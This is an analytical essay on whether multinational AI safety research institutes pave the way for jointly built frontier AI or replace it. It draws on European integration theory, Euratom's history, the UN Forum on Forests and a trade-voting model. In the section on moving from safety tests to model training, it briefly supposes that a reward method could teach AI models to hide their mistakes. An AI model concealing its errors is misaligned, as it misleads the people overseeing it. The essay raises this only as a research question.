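# Whether joint AI safety research institutes lead to pooled AI development or replace it

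## Joint safety research, pooled development and the two predictions

A joint AI safety research institute is a body that several states run together to study how to test AI systems and make them safe. It does not build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for use. Pooled development is a much larger undertaking in which several states build frontier models together and share the money, computing power, staff and control. National AI institutes already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. On 2 December 2026 seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint research lab. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), they are pooling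 public computing capacity and private investment for the lab.

Joint safety research could make pooled AI development more likely or less likely. Years of shared safety work might give governments the trust, habits and trained people to build AI together later. The same work might also satisfy the demand for cooperation with so little sacrifice that governments feel free to keep racing. A government that hopes for pooled development eventually, but can get agreement only on safety research now, has to guess which outcome is more likely before it signs.

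### Degrees of cooperation

The lightest form of cooperation is exchanging findings. Each government's specialists run their own studies and share what they choose to, such as that a safeguard failed under a certain kind of attack. Joint tests require more cooperation, because the participants have to agree on a protocol, apply it to the same model and compare results. They need some access to the model, but it can stay with the company that made it.

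An institute with its own staff and computing power needs a budget, a site, rules about who may see what, and agreements with AI companies. Around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the London think tank Chatham House wrote that such an institute would first need data centres and fast computers, but that its researchers would also need privileged access to the companies' newest models and the data behind them. The institute would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for information about them. Chatham House thought that being behind the companies could make jobs at the institute less attractive.

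Members that train a frontier model together must decide who may use it, who holds its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy and enough computers can run), who can order a halt to a training run, and whether members may go on building rival models at home. A research institute can avoid these questions. Joint training is also a bigger step than the others because it competes with national AI programmes for chips and engineers, or replaces them. Sharing findings and tests, or setting up a well-equipped institute, can leave those programmes as they were.

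### The Safety Project, the Collaborative and MAGIC

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes research from development in its catalogue of four possible international bodies. A commission would build scientific consensus, and a governance organisation would set standards. The other two, the "AI Safety Project" and the "Frontier AI Collaborative", are relevant here.

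The Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse, giving them large computing resources and access to models under agreements with the developers. It is modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment, although Ho and colleagues add that it need not be an intergovernmental body. The Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI, especially to societies that commercial developers serve badly. It might build systems itself or buy them, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. The Collaborative is therefore only partly a case of pooled development, because a version that acquired all its models from existing companies would share access to AI without developing any jointly.

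Ho and colleagues also matched each task to the goals it might serve. They gave both safety research and building frontier AI a "maybe" for ensuring safe development and use. For managing geopolitical risk factors, chiefly the competition that discourages states from regulating their own AI firms, building frontier AI again got a "maybe", but safety research got a "no". The difference follows from their argument that the Collaborative, as a capable neutral coalition, could make it less dangerous for any one state to fall behind and could offer its technology to states that accept common rules. A body that only studies safety has no such technology to offer, so it could change the race only through better safety methods or any cooperation its work leads to.

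Secrecy is the harder problem for both. Researchers with access to an advanced model might copy its weights, collect its outputs to imitate it, or learn how to reproduce it, so companies have good reason to refuse them access. For the Safety Project, Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership, separating teams, and varying access by task. Researchers can do much of the testing through a remote interface that returns only the model's answers. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, but older, less sensitive models may be enough for that.

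These precautions make a safety institute possible among states that do not fully trust each other. They also allow its members to work together for years without ever sharing their most sensitive models, which pooled development would require. As I read the evidence, the hardest question for anyone who expects joint research to lead to pooled development is whether habits learned under these precautions would carry over to a project without them.

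Ho and colleagues consider how their institutions might combine. They suggest that a Collaborative, which would build models, would probably study safety anyway and could become a leading Safety Project. They do not describe a Safety Project that goes on to build models.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most complete form of pooling in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs everywhere else. Members would also verify one another's enforcement and restrict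 exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out.

Researchers at the facility would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and try to match their abilities using designs they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems; otherwise, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

MAGIC's declared purpose is also safety, so purpose is a poor guide to which kind of institution a proposal describes. Better tests are whether the members build frontier models together and what they give up at home. MAGIC's members would give up a great deal, and Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible. They also acknowledge a tension between security and inclusion, which they would ease by letting many states join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most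 advanced research.

Pooling can be narrower than this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", roughly the capable states other than the United States and China, can feasibly produce frontier models. Such a partnership would count as pooled development even if American and Chinese companies carried on as before.

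### "CERN for AI"

Public debate often confuses joint research with joint development because the popular label "CERN for AI" covers both. European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do fundamental physics on a scale that no single country could afford. The comparison can suggest joint training of large models, because CERN's members share its machines, or a research institute, because CERN has a tradition of open, basic science.

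Chatham House used the label "CERN for AI" for a body that could focus on safety research without building AI systems of its own. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, Marcus also favoured a CERN for AI safety; he dates his first proposal of a CERN for AI to 2017. But Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, used the label to mean merging frontier AI efforts into a single secure project. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes one facility that would house frontier training runs and a separate agency that would monitor everyone else's computing.

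European proposals use the phrase "CERN for AI" in other ways too. *CERN for AI*, by CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, calls for publicly owned computing infrastructure and research, an idea the network has promoted since 2018. *CERN for AI*, by Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, calls for the European Union to develop its own world-class models.

The Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that works on the governance of new technology, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", according to a reply to a reader under the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The replier drafted it with the AI model Claude. By this account, the label has been used for a public counterweight to commercial labs, an international institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier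 models.

The confusion can distort the evidence as well as the debate. If governments set up a safety institute called "CERN for AI" and later fund a model-building lab under the same name, the institute will seem to have grown into the lab, even if different ministries planned the two for unrelated reasons.

### Three accounts of the connection

On the stepping-stone view, joint safety research makes later pooled development more likely. People who have worked together know whom to trust. Governments find out whether their partners keep secrets and pay their share, and with a working council and budget already in place, they don't have to negotiate everything from scratch. The institute's dependence on companies for access to models could also lead to pooled development, because it gives researchers a reason to ask for models of their own. Political scientists call this kind of pressure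 to extend cooperation from one task to others "spillover".

On the substitute view, joint safety research makes pooled development less likely because it satisfies the demand for cooperation with a smaller commitment. A minister under pressure from voters or allies to act on the AI race can point to the institute, and the campaign for anything more ambitious loses urgency. Chatham House raised a similar concern when it warned that focusing on technical fixes could distract from regulation, accountability and public engagement. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes a related complaint, on the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Both warnings are about research crowding out regulation, so they make the substitute view plausible by analogy but are not evidence that research crowds out pooled development.

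A third possibility, the common-cause view, is that joint research has no effect on whether governments pool AI development. Good relations lead governments to set up joint institutes and may later lead them to build AI together, and without good relations they do neither. An institute would then be a sign of political will, and closing it or doubling its budget would not change the prospects of pooled development.

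Real institutes may well combine these effects. One could train the future staff of a joint laboratory while also giving ministers an excuse to postpone it, and the balance could depend on the institute's charter or members. The three views also leave open whether pooled development is desirable. A reader who fears a single powerful AI project will hope that joint safety research replaces pooled development.

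### What would count as evidence

The test compares two possible futures of the same group of states. Let *p* be the chance that they pool development within, say, twenty years if they found a safety institute, and *q* the chance if they do not, with all other starting conditions the same. The stepping-stone view predicts that *p* is greater than *q*, the substitute view that *p* is smaller, and the common-cause view that the two are equal. Only one of these futures happens, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened in the other from similar cases or from the details of how decisions were made.

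A simple count of successes can mislead. Suppose there are 200 groups of states, half of them politically willing to cooperate and half unwilling, and that 80 of the willing groups and 20 of the unwilling ones set up an institute. Suppose also that 40 per cent of willing groups later pool development, whether or not they have an institute, and that unwilling groups never do. Then 32 of the 100 groups with an institute pool development, compared with 8 of the 100 without one. Institutes appear to quadruple the chance of pooling, although they have no effect in this example.

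If an institute instead halves a willing group's chance of pooling, from 40 to 20 per cent, with the other assumptions unchanged, the count becomes 16 cases of pooling with an institute and 8 without. Pooling still follows institutes twice as often as it follows their absence, even though every institute in a willing group has made pooling less likely.

The opposite mistake, concluding that a research institute prevented pooled development, is just as easy to make. Governments may found an institute because talks on deeper cooperation have failed. If they never build AI together afterwards, they might not have done so without the institute either.

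Timing and personnel help to separate the three views. The stepping-stone view would gain support if governments that opposed joint building when they founded an institute later changed their minds because of its work, or if its staff, security rules and cost-sharing formula reappeared in the joint project. The substitution view would gain support if a serious proposal for pooled development lost money or supporters after the institute opened, and officials cited the institute as their reason for declining. The common-cause view would gain support if research and building both rose and fell with diplomatic relations, and the negotiators of a joint project made no use of the institute's people or rules. None of these signs is conclusive alone. For example, officials may cite an institute to excuse a refusal they had already decided on.

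The record of AI institutions begins in 2023 and is too short to support such comparisons alone. Theories of integration and formal models of races show how each effect might work, and the histories of joint space, fusion and climate programmes show what followed when governments started with modest cooperation. Surveys of officials on loan to international bodies, experiments on public support for partial measures, and the wording of founding charters test particular steps in the argument.

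## What integration theory says about cooperation spreading between tasks

The idea that cooperation spreads from one task to the next is about eighty years old. Political scientists developed it mainly by studying, and often supporting, the integration of Western Europe after the Second World War. That integration includes the idea's best success and a clear failure in nuclear power, a strategic technology, so it is closely relevant to whether a safety institute might grow into an AI developer.

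### Mitrany and Haas

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, thought in the 1940s that plans for a world constitution were a poor route to peace. He wanted states to hand specific practical jobs to international agencies and let the results win people over. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) urged experts to stop offering ideal formulae and give the public "hard facts and practicable measures". His approach became known as functionalism because an agency's function was to determine its form and powers. An agency for river traffic, for instance, would have only the members and authority it needed for that job.

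According to Schmitter's *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002), Mitrany expected that as experts solved more shared problems, the people who benefited would shift their loyalty to the agencies, which would make further cooperation easier. Eventually, he expected those loyalties to outweigh loyalty to national governments.

Mitrany also assumed that technical agencies would reach answers nobody disputed. Critics find this naive and undemocratic, although *International functionalism and democracy* treats the assumption as one the rest of the theory can do without. The same problem arises in AI safety, where engineers can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but deciding what rate is acceptable is a political matter.

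Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, developed neofunctionalism, which kept functionalism's focus on practical tasks but brought politics back in. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, quote his definition of integration as a process in which political actors shift their "loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre". Haas expected actors to make this shift out of self-interest, as they found that the joint body could deliver things their own governments could not.

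Leon Lindberg, the other leading early neofunctionalist, left loyalty out of his definition of integration and kept only expectations and activities. An AI institute would meet his standard if it became the place where officials and researchers expect to get things done, even if their national loyalties did not change.

### Three kinds of spillover

Functional spillover starts when governments cooperate on a task that they cannot do well without cooperating on another. For example, a common market in coal and steel works badly if raw materials cannot move smoothly between countries, so governments that want the market to succeed come under pressure to cooperate on transport too. They can refuse, but then they have to accept poor results in coal and steel.

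Niemann and Schmitter give a stronger example from later European history. Once governments agreed to remove border checks between member states, anyone who entered one country could travel on to the others. Each government then depended on its neighbours' visa rules, asylum decisions and external border controls, which pushed them towards common policies. The pressure was strong because governments cared a lot about the original goal and the tasks were closely linked. Where either condition is missing, governments can more easily tolerate the problem.

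In political spillover, the pressure for further integration comes from people. Haas concentrated on trade unions, business associations and political parties. When a joint body starts making decisions that affect these groups, they organise across borders to lobby it, and ask for more joint decisions if they like the results. Lindberg paid more attention to government officials. European working groups and committees brought thousands of them into regular contact, and he expected them to get into the habit of looking for joint solutions. Researchers have since tested this by surveying officials whom governments lend to international bodies.

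In cultivated spillover, the joint body's own staff help spread cooperation to new tasks. The High Authority, and later the European Commission, could broker deals in which each government conceded something in one field and gained something in another. Staff also had their own reasons to want a larger mandate, and they built contacts with national officials and interest groups who could help them get it.

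At first Haas thought spillover would be more or less automatic, and he predicted that Europe would become a political community before the common market's twelve-year transition period ended. His second major study, *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), was less encouraging. It examined the International Labour Organization (ILO), where unions and employers sit alongside governments, which should favour political spillover. According to Ruggie and colleagues' introduction to the book (2008), Haas concluded that the ILO had built up a meaningful body of labour law but had not risen above the politics of its member governments. Its members wanted different things, so they could agree on little beyond neutral technical services. A worldwide AI safety institute could easily be limited in the same way, to publishing test methods that nobody objects to.

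Later in his career Haas identified features that help an international organisation learn and expand. Ruggie and colleagues list these as an effective head, a budget that members do not fully control, professional staff hired on merit, openness to outside advice, and a membership without deep political divisions. Founders can write most of these into an institute's rules, but not the last one.

### Schmitter's other outcomes

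Philippe Schmitter, a student of Haas, applied the theory in the 1960s to Central and South America, where regional schemes ran into trouble, and came away with a less hopeful version. In his version, a joint body runs into a crisis, perhaps because it has disappointed its members or they think it shares out the benefits unfairly. The members then reconsider how many tasks it should have (its scope) and how much authority (its level). Spillover, in which both increase, is only one possible result.

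The table below lists Schmitter's outcomes with invented examples for a safety institute. "Retrench" comes from an earlier version of his list, which Stumpf sets out in *The further development of Neofunctionalism*.

| Outcome | Tasks | Authority | What it might look like for a safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | More | More | Members let it train frontier models and decide who may use them |
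| Spill-around | More | Same | Members create separate bodies for chips, incidents and standards, and keep control of each |
| Build-up | Same | More | It gains the power to demand models for testing, but still only tests |
| Retrench | Fewer | More | It drops research on cyberattacks, while members decide more of the rest jointly |
| Muddle-about | Same | Same | Members quarrel over access and carry on under the old rules |
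| Spill-back | Fewer | Less | A government withdraws its staff and cancels joint tests |
| Encapsulation | Settled | Settled | It runs useful tests for decades and does nothing else |

Schmitter considered encapsulation the normal outcome. Governments look for an arrangement that meets their minimum shared goals, then try to seal it off from outside disturbance. Hundreds and perhaps thousands of such organisations provide a service and leave their members as sovereign as before. Schmitter thought spillover became more likely once a joint body had survived several crises and gathered its own rules, lobbies and supporters, as the European Union had. Mistrust makes governments cautious in young organisations, which would include a new AI institute.

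One of Schmitter's hypotheses is that satisfied members leave a joint body alone, mildly dissatisfied members may give it more tasks or money to fix the problem, and badly dissatisfied members pull back. This is a difficulty for the stepping-stone view, because an institute that does its narrow job well would give governments little reason to enlarge it. If Schmitter is right, an institute whose researchers are often refused access by companies is more likely to grow than one with cordial access to every model, provided that its members blame the companies and not the institute.

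He also came to see that Western Europe had been unusual, because all the member states were democracies, their citizens could organise freely across borders, and another organisation handled the region's external security. A group of European or other allied democracies could reproduce some of these conditions for AI, but an institute that included both the United States and China could not. No group could leave security to another organisation, because AI is itself a security matter.

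### High politics, domestic interests and public opposition

In the "empty chair" crisis of 1965, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, largely paralysed the European Community by keeping France's representatives away. Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, offered an explanation that remains a problem for integration theory. He argued that governments will take chances in "low politics", such as trade and farming, because they can make up a loss on one deal with a gain on another. They will not do so in "high politics", meaning foreign policy, national security and the use of force, because no gain elsewhere compensates for losing something vital.

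Hoffmann added that cooperation can make governments more guarded. Supporters of integration hoped to strip away sovereignty gradually, like the leaves of an artichoke, but he replied that governments watch the heart more closely as the leaves disappear. He also noticed that a movement can hold together people with incompatible goals as long as nobody has to choose between them. A safety institute could do this for years, with some members hoping to pool AI development and others hoping to avoid it, until someone proposes a training run and they have to choose.

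Haas denied that there was a clear line between high and low politics and expected European integration to extend from one to the other. Later neofunctionalists pointed out that neither de Gaulle nor Margaret Thatcher stopped the Community from gaining tasks and authority in the long run, but most of that growth was in economic and legal matters. Schmitter conceded that most international organisations become encapsulated, or confined to their existing tasks, long before they reach anything as sensitive as high politics. Governments that regard frontier AI as part of their national security already place it among the functions they are least willing to share.

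In the early 1990s Andrew Moravcsik developed a rival theory, liberal intergovernmentalism. It holds that governments decide what they want mainly on the basis of economic interests at home, bargain with one another, and then set up joint bodies to make sure everyone keeps to the bargain. Habits of cooperation and enthusiastic staff matter much less in this theory. Moravcsik also complained that neofunctionalists could not predict which domestic groups would push for what. Schmitter answered that the two theories would be hard to tell apart if Moravcsik accepted that firms and associations working across borders also influence governments.

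Moravcsik's complaint is useful here because it focuses on who would gain from pooled AI development. The leading AI companies would probably lobby against a publicly funded competitor. Countries without a frontier company, and university researchers short of computing power, would gain more. On this account, we would expect countries that lag behind to pool development whether or not they had first founded a safety institute. The common-cause view predicts something similar.

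In 1975 Haas himself declared regional integration theory obsolescent and argued that researchers should study the wider interdependence among states. But in a 2004 introduction to *The Uniting of Europe*, he wrote that revised versions had given the approach a new lease of life. The revived theory was more modest than the original. In Arne Niemann's version, a functional link between tasks has an effect only if the people in charge find it compelling, and attachment to sovereignty or domestic problems can stop or reverse the process.

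As early as 1963, Lindberg set two conditions for cooperation to spread between tasks. The first task must be expansive, meaning it depends on other tasks, and the member states must have the will to proceed. By including the second condition, Lindberg concedes much to the common-cause view.

Early theorists overlooked public opposition, expecting voters to accept integration as long as it brought prosperity. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks made voters central to their 2008 theory of "postfunctionalism", arguing that referendums, party competition and national identity now limit what governments can agree. Schmitter also admits that public controversy came later than neofunctionalists expected and did more to hold integration back than to advance it. A safety institute could avoid most of this opposition, since few people have strong feelings about test protocols. A joint project to build powerful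 AI would attract far more attention, so serious opposition might first appear when governments try to move from joint safety research to joint development, which is the step the stepping-stone view is meant to explain.

### Coal and steel, and then the atom

The Coal and Steel Community is the standard success story. Its treaty came into force in 1952, and in March 1957 the same six governments signed the Treaties of Rome, which created a general common market and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Haas published his book the following year, and the sequence of events seemed to support his argument.

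The details fit functional spillover less well. Jean Monnet, the French official who had inspired the coal and steel plan, favoured extending integration to energy, transport and atomic power, roughly the path functional spillover would suggest. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, proposed this in April 1955. According to the historian Frances Lynch, his Dutch counterpart, Jan Willem Beyen, proposed a general common market as an alternative on the same day, and the French government supported neither. The common market, which went furthest, was therefore a rival to the sector-by-sector approach.

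An outside shock, the Suez Crisis of 1956, then helped to close the deal. According to *The failure of Euratom* by CVCE, a Luxembourg centre that documents European integration, France gave Euratom priority over the common market until the crisis disrupted Europe's oil supply. France then made concessions on the market, and Germany took a softer line on Euratom. Intergovernmentalists would see this as an ordinary bargain. The Coal and Steel Community may still have helped, but mostly by example. In *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy*, Guzzetti (1995) judges that the Community only partly met its objectives but showed what European cooperation could achieve.

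Monnet had higher hopes for Euratom than for the common market. Nuclear power looked like an ideal case for functional spillover because it was new and very expensive, few established interests stood in the way, and the six countries badly wanted to depend less on imported oil.

CVCE's *The causes of the failure* describes how conflicting national interests undermined Euratom. France wanted its partners to help pay for a uranium enrichment plant and wanted to monitor Germany's nuclear plans, but it also meant to run its own military and energy programmes independently. French reactors used natural uranium, which France had. The other members had no weapons programmes and preferred American reactors, which used enriched uranium. Euratom signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in November 1958, and France's partners bought American power stations and fuel.

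Governments also refused to give Euratom's Commission strong powers. Its head, Étienne Hirsch, offended de Gaulle by approaching the United States on his own in 1961 and lost his post the next year. The High Authority for coal and steel had its own income, but Euratom depended on national contributions, and each government wanted Euratom to spend as much in its country as it contributed. The Joint Research Centre ended up spread across Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. Euratom's work also came to seem less urgent as fears of an oil shortage faded. After a crisis in 1965 and stagnation from 1967 to 1969, Euratom turned to research such as fusion and, as *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* recounts, abandoned its plans for an industrial policy and a commercial reactor.

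Euratom moved in the opposite direction from what the stepping-stone view predicts. It set out to build, and kept the research when that failed. The comparison with the common market is useful because the same six governments signed both treaties on the same day, so relations among them cannot easily explain why the common market grew and Euratom shrank. The nuclear project differed in having military uses, competing national designs, and an outside supplier with a product ready to sell. All three apply to frontier AI. A group of middle powers that set out to build a joint model would have to keep its members from buying an American one instead. Still, the two projects differed in many other ways, and a single comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

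### From safety tests to model training

For functional spillover to occur in AI, each step of cooperation would have to create a need for the next. An institute might begin by sending questions to a company's model and studying the answers. Its researchers would soon want more access, because some dangerous behaviour is easier to find by examining a model's internal workings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that close joint testing may require privileged access to both the models and the systems used to test them.

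Bucknall and colleagues point out that some of the most advanced safety research needs a great deal of computing power, so states that do such research together may have to build and maintain a shared cluster. They compare the possible savings to those of CERN and the International Space Station.

An institute with a computing cluster could find reasons to train models itself. Suppose researchers suspect that a certain way of rewarding models teaches them to hide their mistakes. The cleanest test is to train two models that differ only in how they are rewarded, and no company is obliged to do this for them. If the effect appears in small models, researchers will want to know whether it also appears in large ones. By the time the institute can answer, it will have chips, engineers and experience with large training runs, which are most of what a joint development project needs.

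However, governments have an easier alternative to each step. They can pass a law requiring companies to give testers access, rent computers, experiment on small models and on models whose weights are already public, or pay a company to run the largest experiments. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the institute has an even chance of completing each of four steps: from simple tests to deep access, then to a shared cluster, then to training small models, and then to training frontier models. The chance of completing all four is then ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent.

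The last step is probably the hardest, because the institute can train a research model, study it and delete it without its members having to settle who would control a frontier model. A determined director could still push members to take that step, which would be an example of cultivated spillover, and a charter that lets willing members pay for extra activities would make this easier. But the experiments themselves don't require members to give up their national projects.

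### What rivals can safely share

An institute's membership also limits what it can study. Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of research against four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

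The researchers judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing a training run used. It can often confirm a fact without revealing much else, although inspectors in a data centre might learn things they were not supposed to. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting accidents, and mostly consist of what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a cluster bought for safety research can also train dangerous models. Evaluations can be risky too, since the techniques that draw out a model's full abilities in a test may also help a rival improve its own models. The researchers do not advise against all cooperation in the harder areas.

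The areas where countries can cooperate most easily are the least likely to create a need for joint models, which is a problem for the stepping-stone view. An accident-reporting standard works well even if every country builds its own AI. A shared computing cluster is much more likely to lead to joint training, but rivals have good reason to avoid sharing one.

Let *c* measure how closely a research topic is tied to frontier capabilities. As *c* rises, so do the risk *r*(*c*) of sharing the work and the pressure *f*(*c*) to go on to joint development. If the partners accept only topics whose risk is below some limit *t*, the pressure can't exceed the value of *f* at the point where *r*(*c*) reaches *t*. Rivals have a low limit and so feel little pressure, while close allies tolerate more risk and can choose topics that create more. Functional spillover is therefore weakest between the United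 States and China, where pooled development would do most to end the race.

A topic's value of *c* can change. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, as a safety technique that also improved performance. When a shared topic shifts towards capabilities, allies might deepen their cooperation, while rivals would have a reason to stop. Secrets can also lose their value. Guzzetti recounts that European governments saw nuclear research as a poor candidate for joint work because it touched vital national interests. After the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, the United States had less to gain from total secrecy and began to encourage European collaboration, which helped create CERN. However, CERN was for basic physics, and France later built its own bomb.

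Political and cultivated spillover do not depend on *c* in the same way. Chinese and American researchers who spend years working together on accident reporting could come to trust one another as much as colleagues who share a computing cluster. Rivals who hope to reach pooled development would have to rely mainly on these effects, because they would have little technical need to pool their work.

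Verification is a partial exception because it would remove an obstacle to building AI together, though it creates hardly any pressure to do so. Members of a joint project would want proof that none of them was secretly training a rival model. Bucknall and colleagues expect governments to trust verification tools more if they helped to develop them, and suggest testing the tools on a shared research cluster. The same tools would also let rivals agree on limits and check compliance while each kept building its own AI. Something similar happened in the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment. Their work helped the two governments make progress on arms control, but both countries kept their own weapons programmes.

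## How a lighter institution can take the place of a deeper one

The substitute view is right only if the institute makes pooled development less likely, for example by changing what voters ask for or how much money is left for a joint laboratory. Encapsulation alone does not show this, because an institute can stay small without having that effect. The effect could come about in four main ways, which can operate together but would each leave different evidence.

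### Credit, cover, cost and venue

The simplest mechanism is that leaders get political credit for founding an institute. Voters or allies press a leader to do something about the AI race, and the leader helps to found an institute and announces it at a summit. Voters can see that the institute exists but can't easily judge how much it changes, so many of them assume that the government has dealt with the problem. Governments that want pooled development then have less public support for it, and governments that oppose it no longer lose support by refusing.

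Research on trade supports the idea that international agreements earn leaders credit. According to *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, trade agreements help leaders stay in office by showing voters what they are doing. But those leaders give up trade barriers, which can win them the support of interest groups. A leader who founds a safety institute might get similar credit without giving up anything.

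An institute can also make the race easier to defend. Critics object that companies are building systems nobody understands. Once a public body tests those systems, ministers can answer that experts are watching, and companies can advertise that their models were tested. Some people who would have opposed an unsupervised race will tolerate a supervised one, and a joint project to replace it seems less urgent. This mechanism requires only a change in public approval. It is separate from the one in formal models of races, where developers may take bigger risks when safety improves.

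The argument has already come up in Britain, which founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, reports the claim that Britain does not need rules on the models themselves because the institute already provides that protection. Ritchie replies that the institute's job is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government. It can't make a company cooperate, and if it found a serious risk it could only recommend a remedy.

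A third mechanism is competition for resources, since a joint institute uses money, specialists and negotiating time that a deeper project would also need. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, describes such competition in particle physics. When American scientists wanted to upgrade Brookhaven National Laboratory in the early 1980s, The New York Times called for more American participation in CERN instead. Congress later considered a $5 billion machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, while CERN was working on a similar one at nearly one-eighth of the cost. Frazier thinks the cheaper CERN machine probably influenced the House of Representatives' 1992 vote to halt funding. Several CERN members had already mothballed their national physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN.

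In these cases, however, a joint laboratory displaced national ones. A joint safety institute could therefore help pooled development if it drew engineers and chips away from national AI programmes.

The effect also depends on the institute's size. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, lost nearly half of its annual operating budget in 2017 when it lost $2 million from the United States. A body that cheap could not deprive a joint AI laboratory of the funds it needs, but it could take up a lot of experts' time. The IPCC's volunteers received more than 142,000 comments on the drafts of one report. They usually have six or seven years to prepare each round of reports, and Frazier expects that an AI panel would have to work much faster. Political credit depends less on size, so a cheap institute might earn its founders as many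 headlines as an expensive one and leave them more money to spend on competing in AI development.

The fourth mechanism is a change of venue. A government that dislikes a binding proposal in one international body can offer a voluntary programme in another, send its senior officials there and announce its achievements there. Other governments follow, since a binding agreement without a major power is worth less to them, and the original talks lose momentum. Critics said the Asia-Pacific Partnership worked this way. The United States, Australia and four Asian countries launched this technology programme in 2005 outside the Kyoto Protocol and its binding climate targets. A government that wanted to prevent pooled AI development might similarly be among the most enthusiastic supporters of a safety institute.

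### The UN Forum on Forests

The UN Forum on Forests is a well-known example of an institution that governments made weak on purpose. *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov 2005) describes how governments repeatedly failed to agree on a policy against deforestation, then created the forum, which began in 2000 and had no power to make decisions. Dimitrov's explanation is that there is a norm that governments should tackle environmental problems together. Abandoning the deadlocked talks would have broken this norm, and a forum without powers let governments follow it without being bound by a treaty.

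By 2019 Dimitrov had developed this into a theory of "empty institutions", meaning international bodies that governments design without the capacity to make or carry out policy. An empty institution can hide the failure of the talks that produced it and then discourage new talks. In an interview for Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), he gave the Forum and the Copenhagen Accord on climate change as examples and said that states use such bodies as an excuse to say "We don't need anything else".

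The Forum's early record fits his description fairly well. It took over a set of proposals for sustainable forestry from five years of international talks. Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms* reports that by 2004 most countries had not decided whether to carry them out. The European Union had predicted that the May 2005 session would be a turning point. Delegates there provisionally agreed on four goals, which included reversing the loss of forest cover and the decline in aid for forestry, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 May 2022* (2022). But they left the terms of reference for even a voluntary arrangement for later, and the Forum was still meeting in 2022.

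None of this proves that the Forum prevented a forest treaty. The talks had deadlocked before governments created it, so without the Forum there might have been no treaty and no goals either. The effect Dimitrov described in the interview comes later, when an existing body weakens new demands. To show that this happened, researchers would have to find governments that were ready to negotiate something stronger and lost interest because the Forum existed.

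A safety institute would also have more to do than the Forum. It could succeed at discovering how models fail and publishing tests that developers use. It would be empty only as a response to the AI race, because it couldn't build a joint model or stop countries from building their own. Dimitrov's theory therefore applies better to an institute whose founders present it as the world's answer to the race than to one presented as a testing laboratory.

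### How a partial deal can remove a majority

Levy (1997), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, showed that substitution can happen without cynical governments, when people simply vote for what makes them better off. Levy studied whether a trade agreement between two countries makes worldwide free trade easier or harder to pass. In the model, each person has one unit of labour and some capital, so person *i* earns *w* + *rk*ᵢ, where *w* is the wage, *r* is the return on capital and *k*ᵢ is that person's capital. Trade affects wages and returns, and it also gives people a wider choice of products. The voter with the median amount of capital decides the result.

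Let *A* be the median voter's welfare with no agreement, *B* with the two-country agreement and *M* with worldwide free trade. The two-country agreement passes if *B* is greater than *A*. Once it is in place, worldwide free trade passes only if *M* is greater than *B*, when before *M* only had to be greater than *A*. If *M* lies between *A* and *B*, worldwide free trade would have won a majority before the two-country agreement but not after it. In economists' terms, the two-country agreement has raised the median voter's "reservation utility", the level of welfare that any new offer has to beat.

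The partial deal can't help worldwide free trade in this model either. It passes only if it makes the median voter better off, so it raises the level that the next offer has to beat. A worldwide agreement that was worse than *A* for that voter will also be worse than *B*.

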